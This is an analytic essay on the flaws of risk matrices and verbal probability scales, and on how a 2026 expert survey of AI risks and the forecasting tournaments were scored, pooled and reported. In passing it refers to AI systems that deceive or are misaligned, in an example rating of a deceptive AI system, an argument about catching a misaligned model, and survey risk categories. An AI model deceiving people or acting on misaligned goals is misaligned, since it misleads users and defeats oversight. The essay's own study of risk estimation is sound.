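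The numbers on an ordinal scale give only the order of the levels, so a danger rated 4 for severity isn't necessarily twice as severe as one rated 2. Multiplying the ratings gives a score that depends on how the levels are numbered. A danger with likelihood 3 and severity 4 scores 12, which isn't a number of deaths or dollars. If the levels are renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps their order, the same danger scores 4 × 8 = 32. Renumbering can also change the ranking. On the original numbers this danger scores higher than one with likelihood 2 and severity 5 (12 against 10), but on the new numbers the two tie at 32.

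Reversing the direction of the numbering can change which danger ranks first. Of the 30 oil industry papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined, five gave the worst level the lowest number and the rest gave it the highest, according to JPT. Suppose 5 is the worst level, danger A has likelihood 1 and severity 5, and danger B has likelihood 2 and severity 3. Multiplying likelihood by severity puts B first, with 6 against 5. If 1 is the worst level instead, A scores 5 × 1 = 5 and B scores 4 × 3 = 12. Lower scores are now worse, so A comes first.

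Adding the levels instead puts A ahead of B (6 against 5), as shown in the discussion of Talbot's method. Whether that order is right depends on the size of the steps. If each level represents five times the harm or probability of the level below it, A is 25 times as harmful as B, because it is two steps higher in severity, and a fifth as probable, because it is one step lower in likelihood. A is then five times as large a risk as B, so adding gives the right order. If the levels are instead proportional to the quantities, so that level 4 means twice as much as level 2, multiplying gives the right order and B is the larger risk.

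Adding works on scales with constant ratios because of a basic property of logarithms:

log(probability × damage) = log(probability) + log(damage)

The level numbers on such a scale act as exponents, so adding them multiplies the quantities they stand for. This works only if each level represents the same ratio on both scales. If likelihood rises fivefold per level and severity tenfold, a step in severity should count for about 1.4 steps in likelihood. The total is also approximate, because with tenfold bands on both scales, the risks within one cell can differ by a factor of 100. A danger that totals 7 may therefore be smaller than one that totals 6.

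The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds levels in this way. Assessors rank a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they could control it, and the total sets how strict the safety requirements are. Krisper says the three scales are logarithmic but still objects to adding them, because ordinal scales don't define addition. That is true of scales that give only an order. Levels a constant ratio apart carry more information, although ISO 26262 would need evidence that its own levels are spaced this way.

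Krisper's practical complaint about the standard is stronger. Lowering a hazard by one rank can halve the work of developing the product, and some boundaries between ranks are vague. One exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, while the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. An engineer could defend either rating for something that happens six times a year, and the lower one means much less work. AI companies that rate their own models face a similar temptation to choose the lower rating when a model is near a threshold.

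### Matrices in practice

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They dropped those from before 2000, kept the ones that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and removed repeated examples, which left 30. JPT reports that most of these coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells held smaller risks than some yellow ones. The researchers also varied the widths of the bands and found that, under most ways of scoring, a small change in the boundaries could change the priorities greatly.

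*The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a thesis that shares its title with the researchers' later conference paper, adds that the 30 papers discussed neither alternatives to matrices nor their pros and cons. The selection kept only papers that recommended matrices, so this finding shows how advocates use them and may not hold for everyone. The researchers also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Their own evidence shows that matrices can rank risks wrongly, but it doesn't measure how much worse companies' decisions became.

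Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, several of which apply directly to AI. One example, borrowed from Cox, is of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, and the second gets a higher severity rating because each spill is larger. But the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. A matrix could similarly underrate a chatbot that causes a small harm in millions of conversations, if the frequency scale stops at "often" and severity is rated one conversation at a time.

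Another of the 24 is that a single level hides how sure the rater is, as with Anthropic's "low". Someone who thinks the chance of a harm lies anywhere between 0.1% and 30% may choose the middle band of the UK register (1% to 5%), the same band that someone confident of a 3% chance will choose.

Krisper also criticises failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies ranks for severity, occurrence and detection. Touzet and colleagues use the same three headings in their example rating of a deceptive AI system. A good detection rank can sharply reduce the score, but Krisper objects that detecting a hazard doesn't make it less severe. Detection reduces risk only if somebody can then act in time.

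Raters also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Douglas Hubbard, another critic of scoring methods, found that 75% of answers on a five-point scale are a 3 or a 4, according to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*. If likelihood and severity ratings both followed this pattern independently, 56% of risks would land in four of a matrix's 25 cells. *Risk matrix input data biases*, a study of matrices from industry, found that likelihood ratings were skewed towards the centre of the scale and severity ratings towards the high end.

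### How people read probability words

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of those responsible for the report, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said about 65%, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

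Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings. They began with eleven phrases, decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and ended with five:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
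| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Sherman Kent's "Words of Estimative Probability" reserves "possible" for events that could happen but whose odds analysts have no basis to estimate. AI risk registers rarely make this distinction, and "Low" often covers both dangers that assessors think improbable and dangers they can't judge. Kent's table of probability phrases is less useful for catastrophes, because it has no phrase for a chance of one in a thousand.

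Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" opposed the scheme, and one complained that it gave language a bogus precision. The poets also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway, and Kent admitted and deplored this.

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, tested 41 such expressions on 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Only 16 reached consensus, which Wark defined as at least 70% of respondents picking a probability within 10 points of the most common answer. Among analysts, agreement was 99% for "almost certainly" and 90% for "probably", but 53% for "possibly" and 49% for "serious possibility". Policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities to the expressions than analysts did, so warnings seemed weaker to the people who had to act on them.

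Words for size did worse. When asked what share of something a "significant" portion is, 34% of respondents said no number fitted, and 47% said the same of "considerable". Anthropic used "significant" to explain what it meant by a "very low" risk.

Climate scientists have tried Kent's remedy on a large scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a table that gives each of its probability words a numerical range. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, tested whether the public understands these words, using 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, which reuses the data, participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its authors intended.

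Respondents interpreted the IPCC's terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. "Very likely" stands for a probability above 90%, but the vast majority took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, a news site at Budescu's university. They also read terms for low probabilities as higher than the IPCC meant, so a report that calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" may alarm readers more than intended.

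Printing the numbers beside the words helped, doubling the share of correct readings for the most extreme words. Putting the definitions in a separate table helps much less. The EU food safety agency's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that in an earlier experiment, people's readings matched the IPCC's definitions poorly, and showing them the table improved the match only slightly. Companies that define "low" in an appendix should probably repeat the number each time they use the word.

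Official definitions also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that "likely" means 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for EFSA and 60% to 90% for NATO. Anthropic's argument about catching a misaligned model has four "likely" steps. Under the IPCC's definition, the probability that all four succeed could be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

The damage is smaller when one person does all the rating. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, reports that several earlier reviews suggest each person interprets such words consistently, but interpretations vary widely between people. Some studies dispute that individuals are consistent. If they are, a single assessor's register may be in a sensible order, but merging registers from five assessors is risky.

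### How people read a matrix

Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with members of the British public, using the likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register. In the first, 1,426 people saw made-up flood risks as a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short text. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

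| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Square cells | 7.20 |
| Growing cells | 7.75 |
| Text | 7.21 |

Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small. People read a single risk's level from a matrix well enough, averaging about 6.8 out of 8 on simple questions, but they had trouble comparing risks, which is the purpose of a matrix.

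The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested the labels. Those who saw levels numbered 1 to 5 got an average of 7.61 out of 18 comparisons right, and those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 got 10.39. Some of the questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read directly from the second set of labels. The second group still did better when the researchers excluded those questions, but even this group got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong.

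The participants were not professional risk managers, and they saw only one or two risks at a time, while a real risk register may hold dozens. People already familiar with matrices did comparatively well with the standard design, so training may help.

Colour is a separate problem because people prefer measures that move a risk from one colour to another, according to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments. The leaflet also reports that highly numerate people show this bias most. On the UK register, cutting a probability from 24% to 6% leaves a risk in the same band, while cutting it from 5.1% to 4.9% moves it down one, so a manager who wants to show progress may choose the smaller cut.

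### What defenders reply

Reidar Bratvold presented the oil industry study at a conference, where some practitioners answered that matrices are good communication tools whatever their flaws. Bratvold replied that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. The British experiments only modestly support the practitioners' view. In the first, a standard matrix did no better than a paragraph of text. In the second, people who saw a matrix averaged about 14 out of 24 overall, compared with 12.9 for those who saw text.

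Julian Talbot, who defends matrices, objects that Cox's paper defines consequences in a single, poor table and doesn't properly describe the likelihood levels. Better definitions would reduce disagreement between raters, but they wouldn't prevent the reversal in the two-by-two example, where everyone knows the exact probability and severity of every hazard.

Hubbard objects to arbitrary scales that nobody has checked. According to Eight to Late, he accepts scoring methods that use real measurements and have their predictions tested against what happens. Simple scores of this kind have done better than clinicians' intuition, because people are good at spotting which factors matter but poor at weighing them together. An AI company could build such a score for common failures like data leaks.

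Cox, too, still allows for matrices, recommending at the end of the paper's abstract that people use them "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". For an AI risk register, that would mean at least giving the numbers behind each level and explaining how the two ratings combine. In advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) goes a little further, suggesting that authors narrow the standard range when the evidence allows, for example by writing "Likely (65%–75%)".

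The most thorough repair of risk matrices comes from weather forecasting. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) begins with a matrix that labels any chance below 10% "unlikely" and triggers no warning for it. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. Another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. Only the second triggers a warning, although the first gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain.

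Taggart and Wilke solve this by asking for the chances of at least moderate, at least severe, and extreme rain. The first forecast then becomes 27%, 18% and 9%, and it triggers a warning too. Forecasters mark one cell for each severity level and issue the highest warning assigned to any marked cell. The warning level can't fall when the chance or severity of the hazard rises. Taggart and Wilke also provide a scoring rule, a formula that grades forecasts once the outcome is known. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really think.

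An AI risk register could likewise ask for the chance of at least 50 deaths, at least a million, and at least a tenth of humanity. The answers would form a rough version of the loss curve that Kaplan and Garrick preferred to a single figure. They would also help with another weakness of matrices. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning that users of a matrix can't add up risks, so no number of low risks makes a medium one. Suppose a catastrophe could happen in eight independent ways, each with a 0.9% chance. Each would fall in the second-lowest band of the UK register, but the chance that at least one happens is about 7%, which belongs in the second-highest.

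The repaired matrix still has coloured cells, but it is no longer purely ordinal. Each boundary has a number, and forecasters need probabilities to fill it in. The bottom row must carry no warning, or a warning would always be in force. If the first boundary were 10%, a 5% chance of human extinction would trigger no warning, so designers of an AI version would have to set that boundary far lower. The scoring rule also needs outcomes, which rain forecasters get every day. AI developers could start with harms common enough for forecasts to be scored within a year, such as cyberattacks that cost more than $1 million.

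## What a five-level severity scale did in a survey of 272 experts

A survey can ask assessors how likely each named severity level is, so they don't have to choose between, for example, "severe" and "catastrophic". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this with 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team works at MIT's FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland.

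The researchers ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI-enabled weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

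For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

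Under business as usual, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, counting negligible as 1 and catastrophic as 5:

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | With mitigations |
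|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose abilities, such as deception or weapons design, could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing to deploy AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

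This is a large improvement on the invented register row, with its "Critical" and "Medium" ratings. The study states a time horizon, defines each severity level in writing and gives one estimate with extra safeguards and one without. Experts who think a risk will probably do little harm but might be disastrous can express both beliefs, which a single label would not allow. Because probability is a ratio scale, it is also meaningful to say that experts thought catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about 1.7 times as likely as catastrophe from false information. The data are public, so anyone can rank the risks differently.

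### Averaging the levels

The mean severities throw away much of this information. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, explains the calculation with a risk that has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic:

The researchers multiply each level's number by its probability and add the results, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25, or 2.55.

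This treats every step between levels as equal. But the lower limit for financial loss rises by about $1 million from minor to substantial, and by about $100 billion from severe to catastrophic.

Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, and another has an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have an average severity rating of 3. But the first would cost at most $100 million, while the expected loss from the second is at least $50 billion, 500 times as much.

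Most of the financial bands cover a hundredfold range, so the level numbers behave roughly like exponents, and averaging them is roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the losses. A rare, enormous loss has little effect on that mean. For example, an even chance of losing $10,000 or $100 billion has a geometric mean of about $32 million, well inside the "substantial" band, but an ordinary mean of about $50 billion.

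Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics all have a mean severity of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5%, 21.0% and 16.6%. Experts gave competitive dynamics less weight at the catastrophic level and more at the level just below it. Without catastrophic outcomes, its mean is about 3.2, compared with 3.1 for the other two. Rounding 3.49 to the nearest level would put all three under "substantial", which the study defines as 1 to 99 casualties or up to $100 million in losses.

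Some of the gap between 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics may be noise. Saeri and colleagues give 95% intervals of 16.9% to 26.4% for the first and 12.0% to 21.6% for the second. These intervals show how far the panel's average might move with a different sample of experts.

Averaging also affects which risks make the top five. False information is on the list with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment is not, although its chance was about 17%. Environmental harm is also missing, though PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts its chance at 17%. Governance failure, at about 14%, also had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information. The five risks with the highest mean severity are therefore not the five most likely to end in catastrophe.

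The environmental figure comes from the smallest panel, where one expert changing an estimate from 0% to 100% would raise the average by about three percentage points, enough to move a risk from below 10% to above it.

The means also make mitigations look weaker than experts thought they were. With mitigations, mean severity fell by only 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, but the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%.

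The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* plots mean severity on the horizontal axis and the chance of substantial or worse harm on the vertical axis. Neither axis shows the chance of catastrophe. The chart describes points further up and to the right as both more severe and more likely. The certain "substantial" harm from the example above would appear at 3 and 100%, and the coin flip between negligible and catastrophic harm at 3 and 50%. The certain harm would look worse, although its expected loss is at least 500 times smaller.

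### What counts as a catastrophe

The catastrophe probabilities avoid the averaging problem, but they depend on where the researchers drew the top line. Their rubric, adapted from existing harm scales, defines each level for ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech publishes it in full, and three of the ten columns look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
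| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

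A disaster that killed 900,000 people would be rated "severe", the same level as one that killed a few hundred. "Catastrophic" covers everything from just over a million deaths to human extinction. Experts split probability among the levels but not within them, so readers can't tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities reflects the risk of extinction.

The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The financial threshold for catastrophe was originally $10 billion, but six people who tested the survey found that too low because some of the risks already cause more than that in damage each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion without extending "severe" to meet it. One expert on the panel asked which category to choose for a loss in between. The researchers decided against adding a sixth level because they thought it would burden participants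 more than it would improve the measurements. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have closed the gap without another level, but it would have made that band ten times wider.

The experts also seem to have disagreed about whether to count the damage from one event or the total over five years. The question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over the period, which allows either reading. Several written comments treat $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. One says AI financial scams have already passed that level, and another says the same of cyberattacks that use AI. The study doesn't link comments to individuals, so one person may have written several of these. However, the researchers chose excerpts to reflect patterns among the experts.

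If the threshold is read as cumulative, five more years of fraud at today's rate could count as a "catastrophe". TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes the threshold as deliberately high, pushing respondents beyond familiar concerns. That description fits the threshold of a million deaths, but some of the panel evidently thought we had already passed the financial one.

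In another comment, an expert asked whether harm means gross or net harm. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lose a year's work, the gross loss is $100 billion, even if AI makes society as a whole much richer. A different expert cited a flawed formula for estimating kidney function, which leaves some patients without transplants. Its harm could be measured against a perfect test or against an expensive one that the same patients might never get. The study gave no baseline, so experts had to choose their own.

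Outside the panel, Vasco Grilo raised a similar objection in a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by one of the study's core researchers. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they would change little, AI may not have increased the risks, and may simply be associated with them because people now use it in almost everything. The survey can't settle this because it didn't ask how likely the same harms would be without AI. The objection is stronger for harms that existed long before AI, such as fraud and inequality, than for misaligned AI systems.

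### Deaths, dollars and democracy on one level

Combining ten kinds of harm requires some exchange rate between them. Taken literally, the rubric implies a value per death of $1 million at the bottom of "substantial", $10,000 at the top of "severe" and $100,000 at the threshold for "catastrophic". Nobody intended these values, but they show that deaths and dollar losses don't rise in proportion from level to level.

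Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million it is listed beside, and say that agreeing on a better severity scale would take a separate Delphi study. They also warn that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as money, and that some people find it easier to picture a sudden attack as catastrophic than a slow social change.

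Experts had to use the highest severity level that any kind of harm reached. This rule makes sense for a single overall rating, but it gives a risk ten ways to count as catastrophic. The chance of reaching at least one of them is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one, and may be much higher. Nobody can work out the probability of a million deaths from the results, either. An expert who thought weapons and cyberattacks had a 20% chance of costing $100 billion and a 1% chance of killing a million people could have entered 20% without mentioning the deaths.

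The list of risks included AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems might suffer, but the rubric had columns only for harm to people, property and the environment. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Many found this difficult, and the researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that otherwise the suffering might exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. On a five-level scale, that answer looks almost the same as one from an expert who is not concerned at all.

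In a footnote, the researchers describe their percentages as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and say that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across the 10% line, which they call a reference level for comparing risks. The experts were specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered, and may have been more worried than their colleagues. The low bar for catastrophe also helps explain why the figures are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions.

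The researchers kept the description of the mitigation scenario short to avoid anchoring experts on a figure such as a percentage of national income. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

### Why the 18 risks have no total

Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each may suggest that a catastrophe is almost certain. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be

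1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the 18 kinds of catastrophe overlapped completely, so that one event would count as all of them, the probability would be 10%. With the study's actual figures, complete overlap would give 21.5%, the largest individual probability. The individual probabilities alone don't determine the answer, which could even be above 85% if catastrophes of one kind made the others less likely.

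The risk categories probably overlap a lot. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Other categories are causes of harm more than kinds of harm. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a race led a company to release a dangerous model too early, a single catastrophe could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure and dangerous capabilities. One panellist gave lack of transparency a low rating, arguing that its consequences already appeared under other risks.

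Averaging across experts can also make the combined probability wrong, even if every expert thinks the risks are independent. Suppose half the experts give each of the 18 risks a 20% chance and the other half give each 0%, so every risk averages 10%. The first half should then put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 98% and the second half at 0%. Those average 49%, but combining the 10% averages gives 85%. The actual panel disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe, and a different group rated each risk, so there isn't one set of beliefs from which to calculate a total.

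The researchers did not ask experts for the joint probability. Their press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), says the figures should not be combined. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) nevertheless reports a single number, at least 10% for catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years, and attributes it to Michael Noetel, a member of the core team. The words "at least" make this defensible, since the total can't be lower than its largest part. But readers could easily take 10% as the panel's estimate for AI as a whole, when experts gave more than twice that to dangerous capabilities alone.

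A future survey could avoid the problem by also asking every expert to estimate the chance of at least one AI catastrophe of any kind.

### How the press reported the results

Journalists mostly repeated the percentages accurately but changed what they referred to. The headline of *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (International Business Times, 2026) also says that one in five think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The 21.5% behind this claim is the average probability experts gave to a catastrophe caused by such capabilities, not a share of scientists. Every expert could have answered 21.5%, or about a fifth could have been certain of catastrophe while the rest ruled it out. The headline also leaves out the catastrophe and mentions only the capabilities, which many experts thought AI already had.

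Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by giving one-in-five odds that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that could leave millions dead. But the survey produced no probability for deaths alone, and an expert could choose the top severity level by considering only financial losses. Three days earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had given a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons. Both 12% figures come from the scenario with mitigations. Readers might also take "another" to mean that the two figures can be added, but the risks overlap.

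NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* ranks five risks by their chance of catastrophe, with false information last at 12.8%. The ranking includes only the five with the highest mean severity, so it leaves out misalignment and environmental harm. PPC Land calls the survey's results "calibrated expert beliefs", although according to a footnote in the study, they are not calibrated frequencies.

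The researchers added to the alarm. In the press release, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, called the results "incredibly worrisome" and said that people would treat risks at this level as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The paper makes a similar comparison to dam safety guidelines. These comparisons are fair for a million deaths, where a 10% chance within five years would be extraordinary, but much weaker for $100 billion of fraud spread over five years and many countries. Because the survey puts both on the same level, its results can't show which one the experts had in mind.

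## The case for probabilities from experts and forecasters

The Delphi study's percentages were hard to interpret mainly because its severity scale mixed very different harms. People who favour expert probabilities would keep the percentages but ask about one precisely defined event by a stated date, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100.

Supporters of probability estimates argue that anyone who has to act relies on a probability, whether or not they state it. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would prevent an AI accident that would cost $100 billion. A government that weighs the two and decides not to pay is acting as if the accident has less than a 1% chance of happening. Officials may have other reasons, such as an empty budget, so the inference isn't certain. But if they state their probability, critics can compare it with their own and ask for the reasoning.

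Numbers can also reveal disagreements that labels hide. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes an AI sceptic who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The typical member of the opposing group put the risk at 25%, yet both might write "High" in a risk register. Numbers can show a small rise in risk too, which Anthropic's label "very low" could not do in April 2026.

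### What coherence requires

Advocates use the betting argument to justify probabilities for events that can happen only once. The consistency it demands also limits how people can expect to change their minds. Let C be an event whose outcome everyone will know by 2030. Then:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe if not C)

A person's current estimate of a risk should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who starts at 25% and thinks event C has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if C happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't, and the weighted average of those two figures is 25%. By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of moving to 1% or higher. A sceptic who thinks that rise is more likely should already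 have an estimate above 0.1%.

Coherence alone doesn't make a forecast accurate. For that, advocates rely on pooling many judgments.

### Why pooling helps

Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low. If each person's error has typical size s, and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the typical error of an average of n people is:

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors are independent, averaging 25 estimates cuts the error to 20% of one person's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 25 estimates cuts it only to 72%, and averaging a million cuts it only to 71%.

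*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that pooled forecasts are more accurate than a large majority of the individual forecasts they combine. It adds that the usual explanation assumes independent and unbiased judgments. AI experts read many of the same papers and talk to each other, so pooling 300 of their forecasts probably gives much less information than pooling 300 independent ones.

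### How organisers collect the estimates

Organisers first set the event, the deadline and the rules for deciding afterwards whether it happened. These rules can decide close cases. In spring 2026 a panel forecast whether the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and the median expert gave a 50% chance. On June 12, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

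Participants then answer privately, so a confident first speaker doesn't sway the rest. They exchange reasons and revise their answers if they wish, and the organisers combine the results.

Murphy and colleagues also show participants past data on each question and tie their pay to a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying 10% and 0.13 for saying 30%. Forecasters therefore minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

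For rare catastrophes, the Brier score barely rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs. Someone who believes the chance is 0.01% but reports 1% adds only about 0.0001 to their expected penalty. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that scoring rules may fail to reward fine distinctions among very small probabilities, and recommend training people to judge chances below 1%.

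Forecasters also can't wait until 2100 to be paid. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose "reciprocal scoring", in which skilled forecasters form separate teams and each team predicts the other's median answer, so feedback arrives within days. They argue that if the teams can't collude, each does best by working out what careful people would conclude, which means looking for the true answer. But two teams with the same blind spot would reward each other for it. Karger and his colleagues treat such scores as a silver standard, to be trusted only where they also improve accuracy on questions whose answers people can check.

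### Four ways to combine four answers

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published four members' probabilities for a third world war: 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. The pooled figure depends on the method:

| Method | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Median | 11% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 14.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15.5% |
| Mean | 18% |

The single answer of 40% pulls the mean up, but the median would be the same if that answer were 90%. To get the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.111, 0.111, 0.136 and 0.667. The fourth root of their product is 0.183, and converting back gives 0.183/1.183, or 15.5%.

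Samotsvety took the geometric mean of the probabilities, 14.8%, and rounded it to 15%. But the geometric mean of the chances of *no* world war (90%, 90%, 88% and 60%) is 80.9%, so the two results don't add up to 100%. Using the geometric mean of odds avoids this problem.

Some forecasters go further and "extremise" the pooled figure, pushing it towards 0% or 100%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project did this when it won a forecasting contest run by a US intelligence research agency. Extremising makes sense when people reach the same conclusion from different evidence, because the combined evidence is then stronger than any one person's share. It is harder to justify when they all rely on the same arguments. It can also shrink small probabilities drastically. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, for instance, turns 2%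 into 0.3%.

Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median does quite well in many settings. But a median doesn't measure how far apart the answers are, which matters a lot for AI.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers designed incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

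Participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and Rosenberg and colleagues report those for AI:

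| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In the AI rows, "experts" means AI experts. Their median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

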